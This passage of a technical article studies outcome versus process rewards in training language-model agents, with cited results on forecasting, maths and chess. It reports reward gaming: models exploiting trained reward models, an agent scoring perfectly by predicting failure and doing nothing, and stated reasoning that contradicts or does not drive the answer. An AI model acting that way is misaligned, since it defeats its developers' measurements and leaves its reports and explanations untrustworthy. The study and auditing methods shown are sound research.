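| Average lead over the whole of training, in points | +3.7 | +0.3 |
| Main learning criterion | Missed | Missed |

(Sakib measured final success with faults present for the first set of agents and in a clean environment for the second.)

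With tool faults, sharing schedules raised final success by 5.1 points before rounding. But the main criterion, which measured learning speed, required an average lead of at least 3 points over the whole of training and a lead in every pair. It was not met, because one pair was 0.2 points behind. With grader errors, there was almost no lead. There were only three pairs, and their final differences under tool faults vary so much that the true benefit could be close to zero. Agents trained without faults scored 56.4% when they met faults in the final test, so practising with faults helped about as much as sharing them did.

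Sharing schedules reduced noise. Sakib froze the agents at eight points in training and measured how much their updates varied from group to group. With shared schedules, the variance was 21–30% lower under grader errors and 40–63% lower under tool faults. Six of the eight measurements came from the agent in the pair that showed no lead during training, so less noisy updates evidently don't guarantee faster learning.

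One reason may be that shared bad luck can leave the agent with nothing to learn from a group. With tool faults, 52–54% of the groups that shared a schedule had identical rewards and so contributed no update, compared with about 13% of the other groups. If the booking tool is down for all eight runs, they may all fail, and the agent learns nothing about checking the stock. The agent also sees fewer situations, with 24 schedules per update instead of 192 in Sakib's setup. This didn't obviously harm it, since the agents with shared schedules did slightly better on two kinds of fault they had never encountered.

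Sharing luck can even make the updates noisier, as Sakib shows with a simple task. The agent chooses with equal probability between two actions, only one of which earns a reward, and the grader misses 10% of successes. In a group of eight with four successes, the correct update has a size of 0.25. If the grader's errors are separate, missing one success shrinks the update to 0.19. If the whole group shares the error, the update is either correct or zero, and its variance is four times as large as with separate errors. Across all possible groups, sharing the error lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards by 9% but raises the variance of the update 2.2-fold.

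For a grader that only overlooks successes, Sakib derives the exact condition for sharing to reduce the variance of the update:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2 < \frac{1}{G^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i r_i \lVert S_i - \bar{S} \rVert^2$$

- $g$ is the group's update under a perfect grader, so the left side measures what a shared error wipes out.
- $S_i$ is the total push that run $i$ gives towards its own actions, $\bar{S}$ is the group's average push, and $r_i$ is 1 if the run truly succeeded and 0 if not. The right side measures the noise that separate errors create.

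In the two-action task, every successful run pushes in the same direction, so a group's update is large and losing it does a lot of harm. The left side there is 0.050 and the right side is 0.014. In a language model with millions of parameters, different runs push in mostly different directions. In Sakib's measurements on the tool-using agent, the left side was only 19–27% of the right, so sharing clearly reduced the variance.

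### Subtracting luck known in hindsight

An ordinary baseline uses only what was known before the agent acted. After the run, a developer often knows more, such as whether the booking tool was working. Adding these facts to the baseline can remove their effect on the advantage.

In the football example from Mesnard and colleagues, the victory rewarded Alice's mistakes because nobody knew beforehand how good her team-mate, Megan, was. After the match, Megan's skill is known. The expected result for a team with her is close to a win, so the advantage shrinks to almost zero and Alice's mistakes are no longer rewarded.

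The hindsight information must not depend on the agent's action. If the baseline for the lamp order included whether the lamp shipped, it would equal the reward in every run, all advantages would be zero, and the agent would never learn anything. But if a fact $\Phi$ is independent of the action, the proof for ordinary baselines carries over. For any given value of $\Phi$, the pushes towards the possible actions still average to zero, so

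$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s, \Phi)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = 0$$

where $V(s, \Phi)$ is the expected reward in situation $s$ given that fact. Mesnard and colleagues also prove that the advantages vary no more around this baseline than around the ordinary one.

The lamp order shows how much can change. Suppose that the booking tool is down in 20% of runs and the lamp is out of stock in 25%, independently of each other. If the tool works, an agent that checks the stock always gets a lamp shipped, because it can order from another warehouse if the shelf is empty. An agent that skips the check succeeds only if the lamp is in stock. This gives the same 80% and 60% success rates as before. If the agent checks in half of its runs, the advantages are:

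| What happened | Share of runs | Ordinary baseline | Advantage: check / skip | Hindsight baseline | Advantage: check / skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool down | 20% | 0.7 | −0.7 / −0.7 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Tool working, lamp in stock | 60% | 0.7 | +0.3 / +0.3 | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Tool working, lamp out of stock | 20% | 0.7 | +0.3 / −0.7 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 |

On average, checking still gets +0.10 and skipping −0.10, but no single-run update now pushes the agent towards skipping the check, whereas 40% did with the ordinary baseline. The agent learns only from runs in which its choice made a difference. Sharing a schedule has a similar effect, because the group's average reward then estimates the expected reward under that particular luck, and nobody has to list the relevant facts.

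Sometimes the developer already knows the facts. Mesnard and colleagues cite earlier work on the computer game StarCraft II in which the baseline included the opponent's private information, which the agent couldn't see. In their own method, a model learns which information from later in the run is useful, with the constraint that this information mustn't reveal what the agent did. Developers can also use facts that do depend on the action and correct for the dependence by reweighting, but the reweighting can add more noise than the facts remove.

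In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay parts of a finished run, replacing the actions at randomly chosen steps with new ones from the agent's own policy. Their method reuses the original result, including its luck, wherever the agent is in the same situation and takes the same action as before, and draws a new result everywhere else. Each step's credit is its Shapley value, which is the average difference the step makes over different choices of which other steps to replace. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff.

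They tested this on a task with 100 steps and two possible actions at each. The first action leads to either a "skill" branch, where the last action decides whether the agent gets the reward, or a "luck" branch, where a coin flip decides and no later action matters. A good method should give the last action no credit on the luck branch, and the first action more credit when it leads to the skill branch. Of the methods they compared, only theirs did both.

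How much the method helped learning depended on how noisy the rewards were. Without added noise, several older methods did as well or better. When Li and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to rewards of at most 1, their method succeeded more often than all the others, and the two standard methods, PPO and REINFORCE, failed. The replays doubled the simulation per run, but the method needed at most a quarter as many runs. On a second task, it used 16 replays per run and no longer reduced total simulation.

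All of these tests used tiny environments. In one, an agent fetches a key and unlocks a door on a five-by-five grid, with only 400 possible situations. The credit each step deserved in that test also depended on the agent used for comparison. Nearly every step on the way to the goal deserved credit when the comparison was an agent that acts at random, but the steps after the door deserved almost none when it was an agent that already walks towards the goal while ignoring walls.

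### Scoring forecasts instead of guesses

Even a perfect forecasting agent is subject to luck, because it can't know how an uncertain event will turn out. A simple outcome reward, 1 for a correct yes-or-no prediction and 0 for a wrong one, gives the agent no reason to say how sure it is. Setting the reward equal to the probability the agent gave to the actual result is worse, because an agent that believes an event is 60% likely then gets the highest expected reward by stating 100%.

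A proper scoring rule fixes this. The most common one in this work is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an agent believes that the event has probability $q$ and states $p$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$
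$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only if the agent states its true belief. The second term is the loss due to luck, which does not depend on what the agent states.

As in the earlier shipment example, a single result can still favour an overconfident forecast. Honest forecasts score better on average only because the penalty for a miss is larger, and GRPO removes that difference in size when it divides by the standard deviation. *AlphaBet* extends this finding to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one answer to another.

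Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with a reward based on the Brier score. The model read news headlines from before a given date and stated a probability. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, including forecasts of zero for events that were only unlikely. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the figure was 7.9%, but some answers turned into gibberish, so the researchers had to add penalties for it.

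Their best version was trained with a different method, ReMax, which also avoids the division. The median of seven of its forecasts scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1, and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used one language model to generate questions from dated news and another to look up the answers, so the training needed no human labels. After training on 5,120 of these questions, Qwen3-32B improved its score from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better) on human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

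Those two projects gave the model its evidence, but other researchers train the agent to find it, so the reward also covers its searches. *AlphaBet* splits a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from stating the wrong probability given what it found. Training with a proper scoring rule rewards closing both gaps. *AlphaBet* also has the agent forecast each event on several dates and scores every forecast against the event's outcome, which turns 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks.

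This lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test (with several possible answers, the score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast that spread the probability evenly scored 0.771). But it doesn't provide four times as much evidence, because if an upset decides an election, every forecast of that election shares the bad luck.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a search agent on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions while hiding market prices from it. Its calibration error, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its searches per question also fell, from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254, where lower is better, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, but a gap that small could easily be chance. Every model in the comparison did worse than answering 50% to everything. The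 researchers had chosen questions whose market prices indicated uncertainty, so the training mostly improved the agent's calibration.

Training on past events always risks leaking the answer through a misdated web page. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training on events that haven't happened yet. Each evening, the system gives an agent 500 questions about the next day, stores the agent's searches and forecasts, and collects the answers 24 hours later to compute the rewards. Three small models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training.

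The system discards questions whose answers it can't find in time, and over five days it discarded an average of 35.65% of questions. If late answers are more common for certain kinds of events, such as postponed ones, the agent learns from a skewed sample. The agents could also look up prediction markets, so some of the improvement might have come from learning to copy market prices.

### Learning to explain what happened

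Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a forecast against a single result can teach a model to rationalize. Training reinforces all the reasoning behind a winning forecast, as well as the final number. If an unlikely merger goes through, training rewards the runs that gave it the highest probability, along with whatever arguments they made for it, much as a judge with outcome bias would. The model may then learn to write explanations that fit the known result instead of ones the evidence supported at the time.

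Xu and colleagues describe this as a possible mechanism and don't report an experiment that isolates it. Averaging limits the damage if the model sees each event once, because an argument no better than chance will also produce wrong forecasts and be penalized for them. Repeating the same events removes that protection. Turtel and Franklin's team showed their model each question only once, in chronological order, because further passes led to severe overfitting, in which the model in effect learned future outcomes.

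Developers can reduce the dependence on single results by scoring forecasts against the market price, and some also grade the agent's research against a rubric. A price of 80% is a much steadier target than a result of 0 or 1, and it is available long before the event. But as Xu and colleagues point out, using market prices trades variance for bias. Prices reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes, and an agent trained to match them would learn those errors too. That may be acceptable for a model that forecasts much worse than the market, like the ones above, but an agent meant to beat the market needs to be trained on real results.

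### Where these remedies stop working

Most of these methods work only when a developer can repeat or describe the luck. Shared schedules require either a simulator, a system that replays recorded responses, or a grader whose randomness the developer controls. Developers have none of these when an agent deals with live websites or real customers. They can't restart a conversation eight times with the same customer in the same mood to see what else the agent might have tried. Recordings help only until the agent makes a request that nobody recorded. The luck share is also hard to measure on live systems, because repeating a task shows how much the rewards vary but not how much of that variation the environment caused.

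Hindsight baselines can work from records of live runs if someone knows which facts are independent of the agent's actions. The courier company's own log of outages would qualify, but the number of errors in the agent's run would not, because an agent that makes more calls will meet more errors. Subtracting the effect of those errors would hide the harm done by unnecessary calls. Mesnard and colleagues show that a model of chance can replace this knowledge, but their proof assumes that the model is perfect. An imperfect model can leave information about the agent's action in the baseline and so push training in the wrong direction.

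Proper scoring rules don't require a simulator, only events whose outcomes eventually become known. But they reward accurate predictions, and most agents are also supposed to bring about a result. Suppose a developer asked the shop's agent for the probability that its order would ship and used the Brier score as its only reward. The agent could state 0%, never book the courier, and earn a perfect score every time.

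## Checking for right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Removing luck from the outcome reward doesn't help when faulty reasoning reliably leads to the right answer. Suppose a customer orders a green lamp, and the shop's agent always checks the stock of the white one by mistake. If the shop restocks both colours together, the mistake doesn't lower the agent's reward until one colour runs out before the other. Researchers first measured this problem in maths, where a program can easily check the final answer but not the working.

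### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with about 7,100 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Over several rounds of outcome-based training, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those with the right final answer. For process-based training, the same model learned to imitate human-written step-by-step solutions. At test time, the researchers drew 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote on the answer or with a trained grader. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

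| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
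| Imitation, then reinforcement with PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome-based and process-based training led to nearly the same number of wrong answers, and outcome-based training needed only a few tokens of human-written labels per problem instead of hundreds. But the outcome-trained model used flawed reasoning to reach right answers much more often. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the right answer.

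The exact rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. For the outcome-trained model with majority voting, the rate is 7.9% if both raters must see a flaw and 31.7% if one is enough. For the model that imitated human solutions, both rates are lower, at 4.8% and 18.0%.

The best-known result from this work is that reasoning errors among correct answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but these figures don't compare outcome supervision with process supervision. The 14.0% comes from PaLM-540B, an earlier and larger model that was only given worked examples in its prompt. The model that scored 3.4% was trained first to imitate human solutions and then on scores from an outcome reward model (ORM), whose own labels were based only on final answers.

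Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. In maths, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so an ORM learns to give wrong steps low scores, even in the few solutions that still reach the right answer. When the researchers trained the prompted model on ORM scores, its rate of flawed reasoning was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% when they trained it on final answers.

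This works only if flawed steps usually lead to bad outcomes. An ORM trained on the lamp orders would not learn to give the wrong stock check a low score. Uesato and colleagues expected outcome-based and process-based feedback to agree more in maths than elsewhere, because in other domains undesirable behaviour, such as manipulating users, can improve the measured outcome.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

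*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison of graders with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A PRM learned to predict these labels. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right, so ten steps at 95% each gave a score of about 0.60.

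For each of 500 test problems, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions and used each method to choose one. The PRM chose a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, an ORM for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

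These results come from selecting among solutions written by a model that Lightman and colleagues deliberately left unchanged. They didn't train it by reinforcement, so they didn't test whether a PRM is a good training reward. A grader used only for selection scores a fixed set of solutions, whereas a model in training can learn to write whatever the grader overrates. They also counted a selected solution as correct if its final answer was right, so the 78.2% doesn't directly measure how often the reasoning behind a right answer was sound.

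The ORM and the PRM also learned from different solutions. The ORM's set was about ten times larger, and the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers, which the researchers chose because they were the most informative to label. For a fairer test, they used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small graders on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

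- a verdict on each step from the large PRM;
- a single verdict on the whole solution from the large PRM;
- a check of the final answer.

Training on step verdicts worked best at every amount of data. Whole-solution verdicts from the PRM were noticeably better than final-answer checks, and Lightman and colleagues attribute this gap to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Step verdicts therefore helped partly by catching these solutions and partly by showing where the mistake was.

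Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final answers between choosing with a PRM and choosing with an ORM (14.1% and 14.8% wrong), while Lightman and colleagues found a clear difference. Lightman and colleagues explain this by the amount of supervision. Uesato and colleagues' PRM learned from 9,856 step labels, about one eightieth as many as theirs. In their own small-scale tests, a few step labels and many outcome labels gave similar results, and step labels did better only when there were more of them. Their problems were also harder. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that a solution failed reveals little compared with learning where it failed.

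### Whether outcome rewards improve reasoning anyway

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which made many developers doubt that they needed process rewards. DeepSeek trained the paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using GRPO with two equally weighted rewards, one for the right final answer and one for marking off its reasoning in the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches, although neither behaviour was directly rewarded.

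DeepSeek didn't use trained reward models on reasoning tasks because models learned to game them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models took a lot of computation and complicated the process. These reasons applied to both ORMs and PRMs, and neither shows that outcome rewards produce sound reasoning. The first model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

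Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the condition under which an outcome reward favours sound reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of runs with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gets the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Subtracting it from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the average GRPO advantages in a large group:

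$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Training favours sound reasoning whenever its success rate, $\alpha$, is higher than that of flawed reasoning, $\beta$. Suppose 30% of runs are sound and $\alpha$ is 0.9. If flawed reasoning succeeds 30% of the time, sound runs get an average advantage of +0.84. If flawed reasoning succeeds 85% of the time, this falls to +0.10. If the two succeed equally often, training favours neither.

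Wen and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ can also be higher than $\alpha$. A careful agent, for example, makes more tool calls, so it may hit outages or time limits more often. If carelessness rarely causes failures on the tasks, $\beta$ will exceed $\alpha$, and the outcome reward will train the agent to be less careful.

Wen and colleagues also checked the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model. They had another model judge each solution several times and counted a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. Their results bear on a dispute about whether outcome training teaches models anything new, since earlier work had found that the untrained version of a model solves as many problems as the trained one if given enough attempts. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the untrained model did catch up when only answers counted, but when the reasoning also had to be right, the trained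 model stayed ahead even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on easier test sets, and there was no improvement on one that included many physics problems.

Their own training run was less encouraging. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. After 180 training steps, the model got nearly all the easier training problems right, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can do little about these, because when every run in a group gets the right answer, the group contributes no update.

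### When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

Two studies from 2026 found that outcome training can make written reasoning worse. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose chess moves. The models first imitated a fixed format, in which they estimated the chance of winning after each of several candidate moves and then named the best one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them only for the quality of the chosen move. A second version of the training also rewarded claims in the reasoning that a program could check against a chess engine or the rules.

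| Model based on Llama, 8 billion parameters | Best move found | Chosen move has the highest stated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| After outcome-only reinforcement | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement with checked claims | 54.5% | 98.5% |

With the outcome reward alone, the model played much better, but in nearly 70% of positions its choice contradicted its own analysis. A Qwen model had the same problem to a lesser degree, with consistency falling from 96.1% to 72.1%. A much smaller model showed a similar pattern on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 44.6% to 76.0%, while the share of solutions whose final answer matched their reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With checked claims, accuracy was 76.3% and consistency was 88.9%.

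These models were evidently choosing their answers by some route other than the reasoning they wrote down. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this directly. They cut the reasoning short after each token $k$ and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model would still give its eventual answer. Their measure of causal importance is the average difference between these probabilities and $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens:

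$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If the model assigns a very high probability to its answer before it writes any reasoning, the measure is close to zero.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and asked another model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing.

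Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle with outcome rewards. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them, and sufficiency fell on 17. Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well, so the reasoning had probably never helped. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. First training the model to imitate a few good solutions, or adding the two measures to the reward, raised both without lowering accuracy.

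Outcome rewards seem to improve reasoning when the model can't succeed without it, which helps reconcile the findings. A 32-billion-parameter model usually can't guess the answer to a hard competition problem, so it needs sound reasoning to earn the reward. A chess model can learn to recognize good moves directly, and its written analysis can then drift away from sound reasoning. The studies also differ in model size and in how they measured reasoning, so this is not a clean comparison.

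An agent's tool call changes what happens next, but the explanation written before it may have no influence on the call. A process reward that grades the explanation at each step could therefore improve the explanations without changing the agent's decisions.

Replacing the outcome reward with process rewards can also lead to invalid reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares mixtures of the two in small models on GSM8K. With process rewards alone, 22% of the solutions in a small sample of 45 questions had valid reasoning, because steps that looked plausible on their own contradicted each other. When the outcome made up a tenth of the reward, 60% were valid.

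### Are step labels necessary in theory?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a developer can work out the value of each step from enough outcomes, without any step labels. They assume that each step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards. If confirming the address adds 0.3 to a run's score and checking the stock adds 0.2, runs that do both will score 0.5, and runs that do only one will score 0.3 or 0.2. Ordinary regression can then recover the value of each step from these scores.

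With $N$ recorded runs of $H$ steps each, the error in the estimated average reward of a new policy $\pi$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and the true one must be among them. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there to how often the recorded runs did.

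Suppose that a task has 20 yes-or-no choices, the recorded agent made each one at random, and the new policy always says yes. If the situation is just the number of the current choice, $C$ is 2. A sequence of 20 yeses is about a million times rarer in the data than under the new policy, and researchers had thought that this larger number determined how hard it is to learn from outcomes. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller number is enough. Outcome supervision is then no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", meaning that the extra data needed grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. By this formula, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of runs needed for the same precision by 1,000, although the formula is an upper limit and the true number may be lower.

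Coverage is the hardest of these conditions for real agents to meet. A language model's situation normally includes all its earlier steps, so two runs that differ at the first step never share a situation again, and $C$ in the example returns to a million. The favourable result requires a short description of the situation that contains everything relevant to later events and rewards. The shop's order records might come close to this, but the state of a long negotiation or research project would be much harder to summarize.

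It is also doubtful that rewards add up across steps. If a shipment needs the right address, the right lamp and a valid booking, a correct stock check has no value when the address is wrong. A developer could make the rewards additive again by giving the whole reward at the last step and treating whether any earlier step was wrong as part of the situation, but knowing that would require step labels.

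Even if an agent meets every condition, the theorem covers only how much reward it earns. The shop agent that checks the wrong colour earns as much as one that checks the right colour, so outcome data can show that both are good policies but not which one reasons correctly. Step labels that record whether the reasoning is right contain information that the theorem's step rewards leave out.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. He models a process in which each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so that a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each step. After 20 steps with $\eta = 0.85$, about 4% is left. With $n$ runs and an initial signal of strength $\Delta^2$, outcomes are informative only about steps within roughly this distance of the end:

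$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With 10,000 runs, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the limit is about 47 steps. Ten times as many runs would extend it by only 14 steps. Running the agent repeatedly from the same point doesn't avoid this limit, because the results are usually correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, no number of them gives more information than ten independent runs. Emadi says his setting falls outside that of Jia and colleagues because its coverage gets exponentially worse as the process gets longer.

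How well the final result indicates an early mistake depends on the mistake. If the agent opens the wrong customer's account, every later step inherits the error, and the final result remains a good sign that something went wrong early on. If it misreads a stock level and then corrects itself, the signal fades quickly. But that mistake also reduces the reward very little, so an agent trained on outcomes loses little by not learning to avoid it. The fading matters more to a developer who cares about the reasoning for its own sake. Intermediate checks, such as whether a booking record exists, reduce the number of steps over which the signal can fade.

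Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, turn the question around and ask when a grader can learn to judge steps from outcomes. Their grader writes out a check of a solution, labels each step, and predicts whether the result is right. Only the last prediction earns a reward. The researchers prove a lower limit on how much the written check $Z$ reveals about the true step labels $Y$:

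$$I(Z; Y \mid X) \;\ge\; H(D \mid X) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, X)$$

- $I$ measures shared information and $H$ measures uncertainty, both in bits.
- $D$ is the outcome, and $X$ is what the grader takes from the solution before it starts writing. $H(D \mid X)$ is therefore how unsure the outcome is at that point.
- $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the grader's error rate, $P_e$.
- $H(D \mid Y, X)$ is how unsure the outcome remains for someone who knows which steps were right.

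In maths, the last term is usually small because the steps largely determine the answer. Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first wrong step from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. On agents' runs, the same method raised accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%.

The original lamp example shows how luck weakens the guarantee. If the agent checks the stock in half of its runs, it ships 70% of orders, so the uncertainty about whether an order ships is 0.881 bits. Knowing whether the agent checked reduces that only to 0.846 bits on average. Even for a grader that predicted every outcome perfectly, the guarantee would be only 0.035 bits of information about the check. More runs would let a developer estimate the success rates better, but each outcome would still give very little information about whether the agent had checked.

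### How to audit a model

A developer can start by having people check a sample of the runs that the grader passed, to find the share with flawed reasoning. This share can go unnoticed when the success rate is rising. If the true share is 10%, a sample of 200 runs will estimate it with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The developer needs about 430 passed runs from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing versions from before and after outcome training is worthwhile because Kim and colleagues found the damage this way. Two people should rate at least some of the same runs, given how much the raters on GSM8K disagreed.

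An AI judge can cover more runs, but its mistakes matter a great deal when flaws are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 right answers have flawed reasoning, and that the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 40 flawed solutions and 95 sound ones, so it will report a rate of 13.5% when the truth is 5%. If the developer has measured both error rates on runs that people have rated, the correction is

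$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

which here gives (0.135 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 5%. Wen and colleagues had their judge assess each solution several times and reported results for three rules: one favourable verdict is enough, a majority must be favourable, or all must be. If a conclusion holds under all three, it is less likely to come from the judge's inconsistency.

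The judge also needs a rule for mistakes the model corrects on its own. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes instructions to count a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix it, even when the final answer is right. This is sensible for labelling single steps, but in an audit of whole runs it would make a model that catches its own errors look worse than one that makes fewer visible attempts. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) suggests removing whatever the model has retracted and judging only the reasoning that still supports the answer. For an agent, actions with lasting effects should still be judged even if the agent later reverses them, as when it cancels a mistaken shipment.

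Programs can check some claims more reliably than any judge. An agent's log contains the exact results of its tool calls, so a program can compare them with what the agent wrote. For example, it could flag every run in which the agent said the green lamp was in stock but had looked up the code for the white one.

To check whether the agent's reasoning affects its choices, the developer can use the test by Yu and colleagues, which cuts the reasoning short before an important tool call to see whether the agent still makes the same call. If it nearly always does, a sound-looking explanation is weak evidence of a sound decision. Results on easy decisions need careful interpretation, because even a good agent may be able to pick the right call without writing any reasoning first.

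The most direct way to test for a suspected shortcut is to run the agent on tasks where the shortcut fails. For the lamp agent, these would be orders where one colour is in stock and the other isn't. If success drops sharply on them, the developer has found the fault without judging any reasoning. Adding such tasks to the training set also lowers $\beta$, the success rate of flawed reasoning, so an ordinary outcome reward begins to favour the right check. This is often easier than labelling steps, but it covers only the shortcuts that someone has thought of or noticed while reading the runs.

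## Choosing what a step score measures and how to label it

Before labelling steps, a developer has to decide what makes a step good. A good step could be one that is correct, one that leaves the agent likely to succeed, or one that makes success more likely than it was before. A step that meets one of these criteria usually meets the others, but not always. The most common cheap labels measure the chance of success, even when the developer wants the grader to measure correctness.

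### Correctness, chance of success and progress

With $s_t$ for the situation and $a_t$ for the step, as before, the possible scores are

$$C(s_t,a_t)\in\{0,1\}, \qquad Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t), \qquad A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)=Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\mu}(s_t)$$

- $C$ is correctness. It is 1 if the step is true and follows from what came before, and 0 if not.
- $Q^{\mu}$ is the chance of success if a model $\mu$ takes over after the step.
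- $A^{\mu}$ is progress. $V^{\mu}(s_t)$ is the chance that $\mu$ would have succeeded from the situation before the step, so $A^{\mu}$ is the difference the step made.

Correctness doesn't depend on who finishes the task, but the other two scores do.

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the problem of finding the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The table shows an invented solution with invented chances of success, starting at 40% before step 1.

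| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the squares $x^2$ and $y^2$, with $x$ and $y$ positive and $x$ larger | Yes | 40% | 0 |
| 2. Then $x = \sqrt{133 + y^2}$ | Yes | 30% | −10 |
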